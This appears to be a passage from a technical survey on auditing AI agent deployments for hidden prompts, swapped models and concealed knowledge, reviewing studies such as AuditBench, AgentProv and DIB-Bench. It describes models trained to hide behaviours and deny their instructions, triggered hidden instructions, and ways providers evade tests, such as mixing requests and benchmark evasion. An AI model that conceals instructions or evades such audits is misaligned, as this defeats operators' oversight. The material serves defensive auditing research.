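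Some of the gap comes from the test. Most requests were reworded versions of 450 harmful ones, including misspellings and translations, and GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% on the originals to 23% on the rewordings. The scoring searched for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", so if the phrases were only in English, some refusals in other languages would have been counted as compliance. o4-mini's high score also comes partly from refusing so much. It refused every request in a set of harmless ones that look harmful, and a model that refuses nearly everything will match nearly any stated refusal. Some of those refusals came from the hosting company's filter, but Mittal counted them as the model's own.

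These models ran under a neutral system prompt, so their rules came mainly from training. A model has no text to consult when it describes a habit learned in training, but it can copy a system prompt from its context. Self-reports may therefore be more accurate about hidden instructions than Mittal's scores suggest, unless the instructions forbid disclosure. Self-reports, like answers to topic-only questions, are also worth collecting at the baseline, because a later change in them is informative even if neither version was true.

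### Information that models conceal

Some models use information that they deny having. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of such model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Two learned their secrets in training. One of these gave hints about a secret word that it never said, and the other gave advice that fitted the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender. The third kind, which is the closest to a tampered agent, had an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish. It followed the instruction but would not reveal it.

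A small language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret. With the best methods, it succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instruction, but these methods barely worked for the secret word. The methods do not need access to the model's internals, but they need more control over the input than a chat window gives. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and had five guesses at the instruction, and a guess at the gender is right half the time by chance. A prober who does not know whether there is a secret has a much harder task.

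*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied concealment that the researchers had not created. They asked Qwen models 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Falun Gong, and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller Qwen model gave 26% of the facts, and 73% after further training on honesty in unrelated subjects. That training included none of the facts, so the model must already have contained them.

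No method eliminated the false statements. The researchers could check every statement against their list of facts, but a prober without such a list gets more true statements, still mixed with false ones. The recovered facts also do not include any rule that suppressed them. The prober learns that the agent knows about the regulator and leaves it out, but has to infer the instruction, if there is one, from the pattern of omissions.

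### An automated investigator

An agent can also do the questioning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering the user, inventing citations and having a secret loyalty (covered in a later section). An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

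| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of getting text from the model, which it had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same methods, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an auditing tool, using its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| A version of the model whose internal numbers the researchers had pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

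The helper mattered because the investigator used its tools poorly without one. In two-thirds of the runs that offered an unusual method, the investigator never tried it. The Petri summaries improved detection of models that defer to users who are wrong, from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but the investigator then did less probing of its own. It found the models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries. It also misread summaries that described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, concluding that the model was flattering the user.

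Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool raised it by more than 2.1 points over ordinary conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues note that more capable agents may need less help with their tools. Counting any of ten guesses as a success is generous, since someone who doesn't know the answer still has to find the right guess among the ten. They could do so by testing each guess with its own set of the matched pairs described earlier.

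### Denied and invented instructions

Many operators have commercial reasons to tell an agent to keep its prompt confidential, and the agent may then deny having a prompt at all. An untampered agent with a confidentiality rule, a tampered agent and an agent without any prompt may all give the same denial, so it does not help distinguish them. Agents can also learn concealment in training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often admitted to their hidden behaviours until further training taught them not to.

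An agent's confessions can also be misleading. Casademunt and colleagues asked their Qwen models after each answer whether it had contained anything inaccurate or biased, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. In AuditBench, the models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time following up on them. Grok's explanations of its behaviour in May 2025 were also unreliable and contradicted one another.

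Asking a model to judge answers works better than asking it to confess. When Casademunt and colleagues presented the Qwen models' answers as another model's, the same Qwen models spotted the false ones almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. A prober can therefore give the suspect's answers to a separate model to check. This helps when the falsehood is visible in the text, but it would not have helped with Amram's secretly harmful model, whose answers contained nothing false or unusual.

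If an agent prints its instructions, the prober can ask again in several fresh conversations. A copied text should come out nearly the same every time, while an invented one will probably vary, although a model could also repeat an old prompt from its training data. A better test is to treat the printout like any other reconstruction and run it on a clean copy. If the line Grok printed in February about ignoring certain sources was real, those sources should have disappeared from its answers, and a prober could have checked that without trusting the printout.

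### Behaviour from a prompt and behaviour from training

A prompt that reproduces an agent's behaviour may not be the cause of it. An inverter will write a prompt even from the answers of an agent that has none. Amram trained new copies of a model on the filtered answers of the secretly harmful one, then sampled the copies with no system prompt. Scoring by the base model still separated their answers from those of control copies, with an AUC of 0.94. A prober would have concluded that the copies had the harmful prompt, when they had only been trained on answers produced under it.

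The AuditBench models raise the same difficulty. Their system prompt stated their name and maker but did not mention the hidden behaviour. Someone could write a prompt that makes an ordinary Llama model flatter its users in the same way, and the rerun check would then show a match.

The operator can determine whether the prompt causes a behaviour by removing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour stays. An outsider has to compare the agent with a clean copy, as with the matched pairs, and will wrongly blame the prompt if the provider has switched the agent to a differently trained version without announcing it.

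## Telling altered instructions from a substituted model

Even an operator with full access to its agent can struggle to work out why the agent's behaviour has changed. In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent. The causes included a lower default reasoning effort from 4 March and a faulty caching change from 26 March, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On 16 April the company also added a line to the system prompt to shorten answers, which made the agent's code worse. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A user who blamed the system prompt in March would have been wrong, because the harmful line was only added in April.

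An outsider has the same problem with less information. The provider may have swapped the model, compressed it by storing its internal numbers less precisely, or changed the sampling settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, found that misused settings explained many of the odd test scores users reported. The software that runs the model also affects scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five of these programs using the same model, settings and hardware, and found that the choice of program shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

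### Tests that compare text

Two tests check whether an endpoint, meaning one company's hosted version of a model, behaves like a reference copy that the tester trusts.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, have both copies continue 25 Wikipedia passages about ten times each. They line up two answers to the same request and count the positions at which both have the same character. If the copies are the same, an endpoint answer should resemble a reference answer as closely as two reference answers resemble each other. The statistic is

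*M* = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

Suppose reference answers match each other at 30% of positions, endpoint answers match each other at 32%, and reference answers match endpoint answers at 25%. Then *M* is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. A permutation test shows how often chance alone gives a value this large. In simulations, the method detected altered versions of a model, most of them compressed, with a median success rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models.

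*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one answer per request from the endpoint, but 100 from the reference model. The tester also needs access to the reference model's probabilities. At each point in an answer, the reference model ranks every possible next token from most to least probable. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0 and an unusual one scores higher.

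The tester then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers, as a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the two copies are the same, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere, so 100 requests should put about 25 values in each quarter of the range. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from this even spread:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²,

where *n* is the number of requests and *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value. The sum is zero when the values are perfectly evenly spaced.

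Both tests react to a new system prompt because it changes the wording of the answers. If an instruction to be polite makes every answer begin with "Certainly!", every later character shifts and hardly any position matches. A request for a formal tone makes the model choose tokens that the reference, which lacks that request, ranks lower, so the values of *r* bunch towards one end. Zhu and colleagues gave two models three hidden prompts designed to override safety training. Averaged over all shares of affected requests from 0% to 100%, their test detected the prompts 86% to 90% of the time, and the character comparison 75% to 82%.

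This sensitivity helps in detecting tampering, but an alarm from either test does not show whether the instructions or the model changed, and it can have a trivial cause. On one hosted copy of Mistral 7B, the character comparison raised an alarm in every trial because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, it raised an alarm in only 21% of trials.

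### Choosing between equivalent tools

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compare the tools a model picks instead of the words it writes. Model makers now train models to use tools, and different training leaves different habits. A hidden instruction about tone will change many words in an answer but should rarely change which email tool the model calls. Some agent software also returns only the tool call, which leaves the text tests with nothing to compare. The procedure is:

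1. Write 20 requests, each with several tools that would do the job equally well. One request is to send a short greeting to an address, with tools for Gmail, Outlook and plain email. The tools' descriptions match in length and structure, and the request does not hint at any of them.
2. Send each request 50 times to the reference and 50 times to the suspect endpoint, listing the tools in a random order each time.
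3. Record which tool the model calls. Treat an answer with no tool call, or with a badly formed one, as a choice of its own.
4. Work out how often each copy made each choice. Square the difference between the two frequencies and add up the squares over all choices and requests. Call the total *T*.
5. Run a permutation test with 1,000 reshuffles within each request, and report a difference if the real *T* is larger than 95% of the reshuffled ones.

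Suppose the reference picks Gmail 30 times out of 50, Outlook 15 times and plain email 5 times, while the suspect picks them 10, 30 and 10 times. The reference's frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the suspect's are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the squared differences for this request add 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26 to the total. Wang and colleagues divide the counts by all 1,000 choices, which scales every total equally and does not affect the result. The requests that add most to *T* also show where the two copies differ.

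AgentProv's test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 downloadable models and never raised an alarm when it compared a model with itself. The character comparison did equally well. The rank-based test also separated every pair, but it raised false alarms for two of the 36 models. AgentProv needs 1,000 requests to each copy, which usually cost less than a dollar. It still separated 99.84% of the pairs with 10 kinds of request instead of 20, but only 66% with 20 kinds sent five times each.

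Its advantage appeared when the researchers added system prompts. They compared each of five small models with and without an added prompt, keeping everything else the same, so any detected substitution would be a false positive.

| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based uniformity test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
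| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total false accusations | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The one AgentProv error came from Gemma-3-1B, which began to format its tool calls differently under the customer-service prompt.

AgentProv made only one error in 15 trials, but that is a small sample, and all five models have fewer than two billion parameters. It did less well in a further experiment on six models. Under a prompt of the kind that agent software adds, asking for one well-formed call from a fixed list of tools, it made two false accusations in six trials. It made none under a prompt about safety. Over all 27 trials, AgentProv made 3 errors, the character comparison 18 and the rank-based test 20. The bank's support agent has a long prompt that discusses its tools, so the result under the tool prompt is probably the better guide to how AgentProv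 would perform on it.

Tool preferences may also be an incomplete explanation. Wang and colleagues replaced every tool name with a meaningless string, and AgentProv still separated all 66 pairs of models in that trial. The models must therefore have differed in other ways, perhaps in how often they called any tool. A prompt could change such habits more easily than it could change a preference for Gmail.

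All three tests accepted two models compressed to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, the text tests flagged both models, while AgentProv flagged Llama-3.1-8B and accepted Qwen2.5-7B. A provider can also escape detection by substituting another model for only some requests. AgentProv found no difference when half of the requests went to the genuine GPT-4o and half to GPT-4o mini.

The effect of sampling settings has not been tested. Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely choice even more likely. If a single token decides between two tools, a 60–40 preference at temperature 1 becomes about 69–31 at 0.5. A large enough change in temperature might therefore look like a change of model.

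The tester also needs a trusted reference and a way to offer the model tools of the tester's choosing. The bank can meet both requirements if it buys model access through a gateway, but a customer typing into the bank's chat window cannot.

### The token-count clue

Providers report how many input tokens each request used. For an open model, a tester can calculate the expected number by applying the model's official chat template to the same message and then running its public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If the provider regularly reports more tokens than this, someone has probably added text to the prompt.

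Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, and found that 44% departed from the official template. That figure includes endpoints that reported fewer tokens than expected, or different counts for the same message, so it is not the share that had hidden prompts. Only nine endpoints reported the same number of extra tokens on every message. Five of them had a single extra token, which could be a stray formatting character, and the other four had 6, 7, 12 and 25.

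A surplus can also come from a substituted model. White and colleagues identified the base model from ordinary conversation, but with only six candidates. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) later identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Given 40 answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. Adding a system prompt lowered its accuracy by 6 to 16 points.

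Parikh then tested 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to run. Of the 95 whose token counts could be compared with those of other hosts of the same model, 19 charged for more tokens than the other hosts did, and 15 of those 19 still matched the claimed model. A surplus therefore usually did not mean a swapped model, although all four mismatched endpoints had one.

One of the four endpoints was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick. It billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three test messages, while other hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. A fixed piece of added text would add the same number of tokens each time, but the surplus was 5, 3 and 3. Google's Gemma 4 31B uses exactly 20, 43 and 24 tokens for these messages. The endpoint's one-word answers also matched Gemma 4, and it gave that name in two of three replies when Parikh asked what model it was. The provider replied that it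 served Maverick but did not address the token counts. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.

Another endpoint, for Kimi K2.5, charged for 19 extra tokens and answered like an older model, Kimi K2. The surplus fell to one token when Parikh sent a system prompt, which suggests that the host used a default prompt when the user didn't send one. The answers still looked like Kimi K2's, so the default prompt had not caused the difference. When Parikh turned off reasoning on other hosts' copies of K2.5, they too answered like K2. This host had therefore most likely added a default prompt and, separately, turned off reasoning. A tester who saw the extra tokens and different answers would have been wrong to attribute the answers to the hidden prompt.

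A normal token count does not rule out added text. Parikh found five models, including GPT-5, that could give the current date even though the bill covered only the question. The date may have been in a prompt that the provider did not charge for. A provider could also misreport the count. *Token Inflation* (2026) analyses how a dishonest provider can report too many tokens, and one hiding added text could report too few. Consumer apps do not usually show the count.

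The clue also fails if the tamperer keeps the prompt the same length. For example, if the bank's prompt says "Always mention the dispute process", changing "Always" to "Never" reverses the instruction but probably leaves the token count unchanged. AgentProv would probably miss this edit too, because the change should not affect which email tool the agent picks.

### Nine endpoints, three signals

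Wang and colleagues applied all three tests to nine endpoints on OpenRouter and compared the results with the token counts.

| Endpoint | Extra tokens | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based uniformity test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | Different | Different | Different |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 7 | Different | Same | Same |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | Different | Different | Same |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | Different | Different | Same |
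| Llama-3-8B | 1 | Different | Different | Same |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | Same | Different | Same |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | Different | Different | Same |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 | Different | Same | Same |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0 | Different | Different | Different |

AgentProv accepted seven of the nine endpoints, while the rank-based test accepted two and the character comparison accepted one. Wang and colleagues read this as support for their method, which mostly ignored the added text that set off the other tests. But nobody outside the providers knows which models and prompts these endpoints were running, so the table cannot show which test was right. If a provider had quietly switched an endpoint to a close relative of the claimed model, AgentProv's "Same" verdict would be wrong. Settling this would take evidence from the provider's machines, such as hardware attestation, which a later section covers.

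The signals are more useful in combination. A tester could read them as follows, where "text" means either of the text tests.

| Text | Tool choice | Token count | Most likely cause | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Normal | No broad change | An instruction about a subject that the test requests did not touch |
| Different | Same | Fixed surplus | Added text in the prompt or template | Harmless added text, plus new settings or compression |
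| Different | Same | Normal | New settings, software or compression | An edited prompt of equal length; added text missing from the bill |
| Different | Different | Normal | A different or heavily compressed model | An equal-length edit that concerns tools; a large change of temperature |
| Different | Different | Fixed surplus | Unclear | A new model with a prefix; a long added prompt; a compressed model with a longer template |
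| Different | Different | Surplus varies by message | A model with another tokenizer | Unreliable token reporting |

The interpretation of varying surpluses comes from Parikh's Maverick case, which did not test tool choice. The other interpretations combine Wang and colleagues' controlled trials with the known weaknesses of each signal.

Qwen3-8B is a good test of the table. Both text tests found a difference, tool choice was unchanged and there were no extra tokens. Compression explains these results at least as well as a prompt altered without changing its length. In the laboratory, compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits gave the same results on all three tests, and compression adds no tokens. Ordinary differences between hosts are also common. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked endpoints for random numbers and strings, found detectable differences in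 14 of 15 pairs of providers hosting the same model, and attributed them to compression and low-level software.

The three endpoints with one extra token fit the pattern for added text, but a single token can hardly hold an instruction. In the controlled trials, a system prompt of one space triggered the character comparison on three of five models. The results for these endpoints show that something in the input differs from the official template, but this is far from enough to establish tampering.

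Llama-3.2-3B is harder to interpret. Its 25 extra tokens look like a hidden prompt, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it was large enough to change the model's choice of tools. However, the official template for recent Llama models adds about 25 tokens giving the current date and the date the training data ends. Wang and colleagues left these lines out of their expected count because providers may legitimately omit them, so the provider may simply have used the official template. Parikh also found 25 extra tokens on three Llama 3.3 70B endpoints, all of which matched the claimed model. If the extra text only gave these dates, it is unlikely to have changed the tool choices, and compression becomes a more likely explanation.

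The text tests gave conflicting results on three endpoints. On the two Gemma models, only the character comparison found a difference, which a formatting quirk like the missing space would explain. On Llama-3.1-8B, only the rank-based test found one. Wang and colleagues suggest a difference in numerical precision as the cause, but it could also be one of that test's occasional false alarms.

### Ruling out sampling settings

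None of the three signals separates new sampling settings from the other causes. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed *API-TAIL* to allow for them. The idea is that a new setting makes all the answers slightly more or less surprising to the claimed model, while a substitute model writes a few answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The tester runs the claimed model locally and gives each answer the score

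*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σσₜ²,

where *s*ₜ is how surprising the token at position *t* is, *H*ₜ is how surprising a token there would be on average, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. The tester finds the temperature that brings the total of the scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. The threshold for an alarm comes from running the claimed model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, including different temperatures, penalties for repeating words, and a default system prompt.

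With 200 requests, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 endpoints that the researchers had reason to think honest. When the substituted model answered only a tenth of the requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But the method needs a complete list of ordinary configurations. When the researchers removed repetition penalties from the list, the false alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%.

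API-TAIL still raises an alarm when instructions are added. One endpoint documents that it adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. An alarm is therefore unlikely to come from ordinary sampling settings, but it could come from either a new prompt or a new model. Running AgentProv next would help distinguish the two, since a prompt unrelated to tools will usually leave tool choice unchanged. Nobody has yet tried the two methods in sequence on an endpoint with a known configuration.

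## What output tests miss and file checks catch

Most of the tests described so far compare an agent's answers with a reference, such as its earlier answers or those of a trusted copy. Many companies instead give their agents a fixed set of tasks, grade each answer and pass the agent if enough answers are acceptable. The bank might run such a test on its support agent every night and expect the test to reveal tampering.

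In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DIB-Bench to test whether a stronger judge would notice more. DIB stands for deployment-integrity blindness, which occurs when a deployment passes its tests even though one of its components is not the one its operator declared.

### Grading answers one at a time

Su and colleagues treat a deployment as six components and tamper with one at a time. They ran the untampered version and the six tampered ones nine times each on 120 invented tasks, using three combinations of a declared model and a substitute, which produced 7,560 answers. The tasks were of five kinds, such as choosing a tool, refusing to reveal a secret and deciding whether a policy allows a request. The researchers graded the answers with fixed rules and with two language models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model released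 in 2025. The table gives the percentage of answers that each grader accepted.

| Deployment | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Different model | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| Unauthorised override in the system prompt | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Restricted tool made to look safe | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Override text in the retrieval rules or documents | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
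| Changed record of the supporting software | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Text altered after the model wrote it | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Average of the six tampered versions | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| Gap between untampered and average tampered | 9.0 | 10.6 | 5.6 |

As a grader, GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1% of tampered answers, compared with 88.6% for the fixed rules. It also accepted more of the untampered answers, so the gap between the two acceptance rates is a fairer measure of how well a grader separates them. That gap was 9.0 points for the fixed rules and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. Su and colleagues explain that a more capable grader is better at recognising a correct answer, and the tampering left most answers correct.

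The paper's title is stronger than this evidence supports. The gap was widest for Qwen3-8B, so it did not shrink steadily as the graders improved, and the strongest grader tested, GPT-5-nano, is not close to a frontier model. The data do show that replacing simple rules with a language model did not solve the problem.

Much of the gap also comes from the last kind of tampering. Without it, the gap is 3.7 points for the fixed rules and 2.2 for GPT-5-nano. At the other extreme, the change to the software record seems to have left the answers almost the same, so it is hard to see how anyone could have caught it by reading them.

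The rules caught tampering mainly on tasks that involved the changed behaviour. When Su and colleagues altered text after the model had written it, the rules accepted none of the answers about secrets and 44% of those about policies. The misleading tool description lowered acceptance to 64% on tasks about choosing a tool. Acceptance stayed near 100% on most other tasks. The bank's nightly test would therefore miss a rule about disputes unless it included questions about disputes and the grader marked answers that left disputes out as wrong.

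Swapping the model can improve the score. When Su and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed rules accepted 100% of answers, up from 92.8%. Only a large downgrade, from a 7B model to a 1.5B one, was fairly easy to detect, and the rules still accepted 85.6% of answers.

Even with the pass mark raised to 90%, the fixed rules passed four of the six tampered versions. A stricter set of rules failed all six, but it also failed the untampered deployment, because it accepted only 85.4% of that deployment's answers.

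Su and colleagues also told GPT-5-nano to look for signs that an answer came from a system departing from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of the untampered answers, 52.6% of those written under the tampered prompt and 51.2% of those from the deployment with the changed software record. Checking the flagged answers would find tampering no more often than checking answers picked at random.

The pattern held on public benchmarks. On 600 maths problems, the untampered deployment solved 27.7% and the tampered ones averaged 27.6%. On 16 multi-step banking tasks, the untampered agent completed seven, the agent with a tampered prompt completed eight, and one running the 1.5B model completed four. Sixteen tasks can reveal only very large effects.

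### Comparing groups of answers

The baseline tests caught nearly all of Kröger and Barkett's altered prompts. These results differ because the graders in DIB-Bench judged each answer alone, while a baseline test compares the distributions of two groups of answers. A grader has no reason to reject "Contact the merchant about this charge", which is acceptable advice. But if the bank's agent gave that advice in 5% of its answers last month and 95% this month, a baseline test can detect the change.

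In two further trials by Su and colleagues, the fixed grading rules accepted most answers even though changes to the deployment had altered many of them. In the first, they added a directive through the chat template. The rules accepted 90% of all the answers, although 77.5% differed from those of the untampered deployment. In the second, they raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which changed a third of the answers, and the rules accepted 93.3% of the total. A prober who compared the answers with stored ones for the same tasks would have noticed both changes.

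Su and colleagues did try one method that compares answers with a reference, a fingerprint that identifies the model. With 40 questions and three candidate models, it identified the right model 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Two of the models gave identical answers to 37.5% of the questions, although one had about 4.5 times as many parameters as the other. The fingerprint gives no information about the other five components, because it is meant to identify the same model whatever its prompt. Other comparisons, such as the embedding test, do not have that limit.

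### How many answers a test needs

Su and colleagues also prove a theorem about any test that relies only on answers. They measure how far two deployments differ by the output shift, ε, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single request, the shift is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two deployments give to the same set of answers. ε is the average of this shift over the requests the prober sends.

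Suppose the bank's agent used to mention disputes in 80% of its answers to "There's a charge on my card I don't recognise" and now mentions them in 10%, a shift of 0.7. If the prober picks requests at random from a list of 70 and the change affects only this one, then ε = 0.7/70 = 0.01.

The first part of the theorem limits how well any test can do. Define a test's advantage as its detection rate minus its false alarm rate. With *N* answers,

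advantage ≤ *N*ε.

For ε = 0.01, the two deployments' answers can be paired so that they are identical 99% of the time. A test can tell the deployments apart only if at least one of its *N* answers falls in the other 1%, which has a probability of at most 0.01*N*. A test that detects 95% of tampering with 5% false alarms has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so it needs at least 90 answers. Multiplying the probabilities instead of adding them raises this minimum to 230, the first *N* at which 1 − 0.99^*N* reaches 0.9.

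The second part gives a number that is always enough. If the shift is ε, there must be some set of answers whose total probability differs by ε between the two deployments. The tester counts how often those answers occur and checks which deployment's expected rate the count is closer to. A standard result about averages, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that this test is wrong with a probability of at most δ if

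*N* ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 20,000 × 3.69, or roughly 74,000 answers.

The range from 90 to 74,000 is wide because ε measures how much the probabilities changed, but not how easy the change is to detect. Suppose the altered agent adds an advertisement to 1% of its answers and the untampered agent never does. A single advertisement reveals the tampering, and 299 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the tampering instead makes a common phrase appear in 51% of answers rather than 50%, ε is still 0.01, but a test with 5% false-positive and false-negative rates needs about 27,000 answers.

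The formula also assumes that the tester already knows which answers became more or less common, and how common they are in each deployment. Someone who only suspects a change needs more answers than the formula gives, both to estimate the original rates from a baseline and to search for the difference.

However, the prober chooses the requests, and that choice strongly affects ε. If the prober sends only the question about unfamiliar charges, ε rises from 0.01 to 0.7 and the formula requires just 16 answers. Kröger and Barkett's high detection rate fits this, since their alterations were strong and, in the religious trials, the questions were on the affected subject. *Trust from afar* reports experiments on GPT-2, an early language model, in which the ease of detecting a modified copy depended mainly on the questions and much less on the kind of modification. One altered model passed every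 ordinary set of questions, but a single request of the right kind exposed it.

### Making the shift smaller

Whoever controls a deployment can reduce the shift deliberately. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied this for providers that secretly swap models. A provider can send a request to the genuine model with probability *p* and to the substitute otherwise, so that users see the mixture

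*P*(mixed) = *p* × *P*(genuine) + (1 − *p*) × *P*(substitute).

The same trick works for hidden instructions. If the bank's agent uses the altered prompt for only one request in ten, chosen at random, the shift ε on the question about charges falls from 0.7 to 0.07. Each tenfold fall in ε multiplies the number of answers the formula requires by a hundred, so 16 becomes about 1,500.

Some changes are hard to detect even without mixing. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their compressed versions, and accuracy stayed within two percentage points of chance (50%). They also ran Model Equality Testing, the character comparison from the previous section, with the false alarm rate set to 5%. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time, and usually at about the false alarm rate.

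A later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable", but this is too strong for altered instructions because the experiments test for substituted models. A compressed model is designed to give nearly the same answers as the original, whereas a hostile instruction is useful to a tamperer only if it changes some answers. The earlier version treated the probabilities that some services report for each token as stronger evidence than text, but the later one found that ordinary variation between runs on commercial services defeats tests based on them too.

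### When the shift is zero

If ε is exactly zero, the first part of the theorem implies that every test has zero advantage, however many answers it uses. Su and colleagues argue that this happens in practice. They tested a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a request contains a trigger. On the 120 ordinary tasks, Qwen2.5-7B with this instruction made the same decisions as the untampered deployment, and 13.3% of answers were harmful in both cases.

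On 58 other requests that contained the trigger, 81% of its answers were harmful. The rate was 48% for Llama 3.1 8B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. Su and colleagues conclude that more capable models carry out a hidden instruction more reliably. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Su and colleagues compared decisions, such as whether the agent allowed a request, but the theorem concerns the full text, so their experiment does not show that the shift was zero. They ran the models at temperature zero, where each request has essentially one answer, so the shift on each request is either 0 or 1. If the added instruction had reworded every answer but changed no decisions, ε would have been 1, and a prober comparing the texts would have noticed at once.

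The small number of tasks is also a limitation. If decisions changed on 2.5% of similar tasks, a sample of 120 would miss every change about one time in 20. Su and colleagues report only that at least 96.6% of decisions matched across all three models. Every changed decision is a changed answer, so any model below 100% had a shift above zero.

The added instruction may also shift the model's behaviour slightly when the trigger is absent, because the model processes it on every request. Borderline inputs, where a small shift could change the output, might reveal this.

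The shift can still be exactly zero in at least two cases. In the first, a changed component, such as an altered chat template, changes the model's input only when the trigger is present. In the second, the provider recognises test requests, for instance because they come from a public benchmark, and answers them with the untampered system, which Cai and colleagues call benchmark evasion. Sending more of the same requests does not help in either case. The prober has to find requests on which the deployments differ, and the next section covers the chance of finding a trigger.

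### Checking the files

An operator can avoid the problem by checking the components directly. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A file check has three steps:

1. When the operator approves a deployment, it computes a hash of each component and stores the list, called a manifest.
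2. Later, it computes the hashes of the components that are actually running.
3. It compares the two lists and investigates any difference.

In one DIB-Bench trial, the declared hash of the system prompt began with c23ca1 and the observed hash began with f957c9, while the other five components matched. The operator learns immediately that someone changed the prompt. The check sends the agent no requests, and it shows the change more directly than any number of the agent's answers could.

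In the main study, this check failed every tampered deployment and passed every untampered one. This follows from the design, because each kind of tampering changed a component on the list. The trials with unlisted components and harmless edits are more informative.

| Change | On the list? | Effect on answers | File check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | No | 33.3% differed | Passed |
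| Directive added through the chat template | No | 77.5% differed | Passed |
| System prompt paraphrased | Yes | All decisions matched | Failed |
| Minor update to supporting software | Yes | All decisions matched | Failed |

The chat template is the most serious omission from the file check. When Su and colleagues put their triggered instruction in the template, the deployment passed both the grading and the file check, but 86.2% of its answers to requests with the trigger were harmful. Adding the template's hash to the list closes this gap. The operator should add the sampling settings too.

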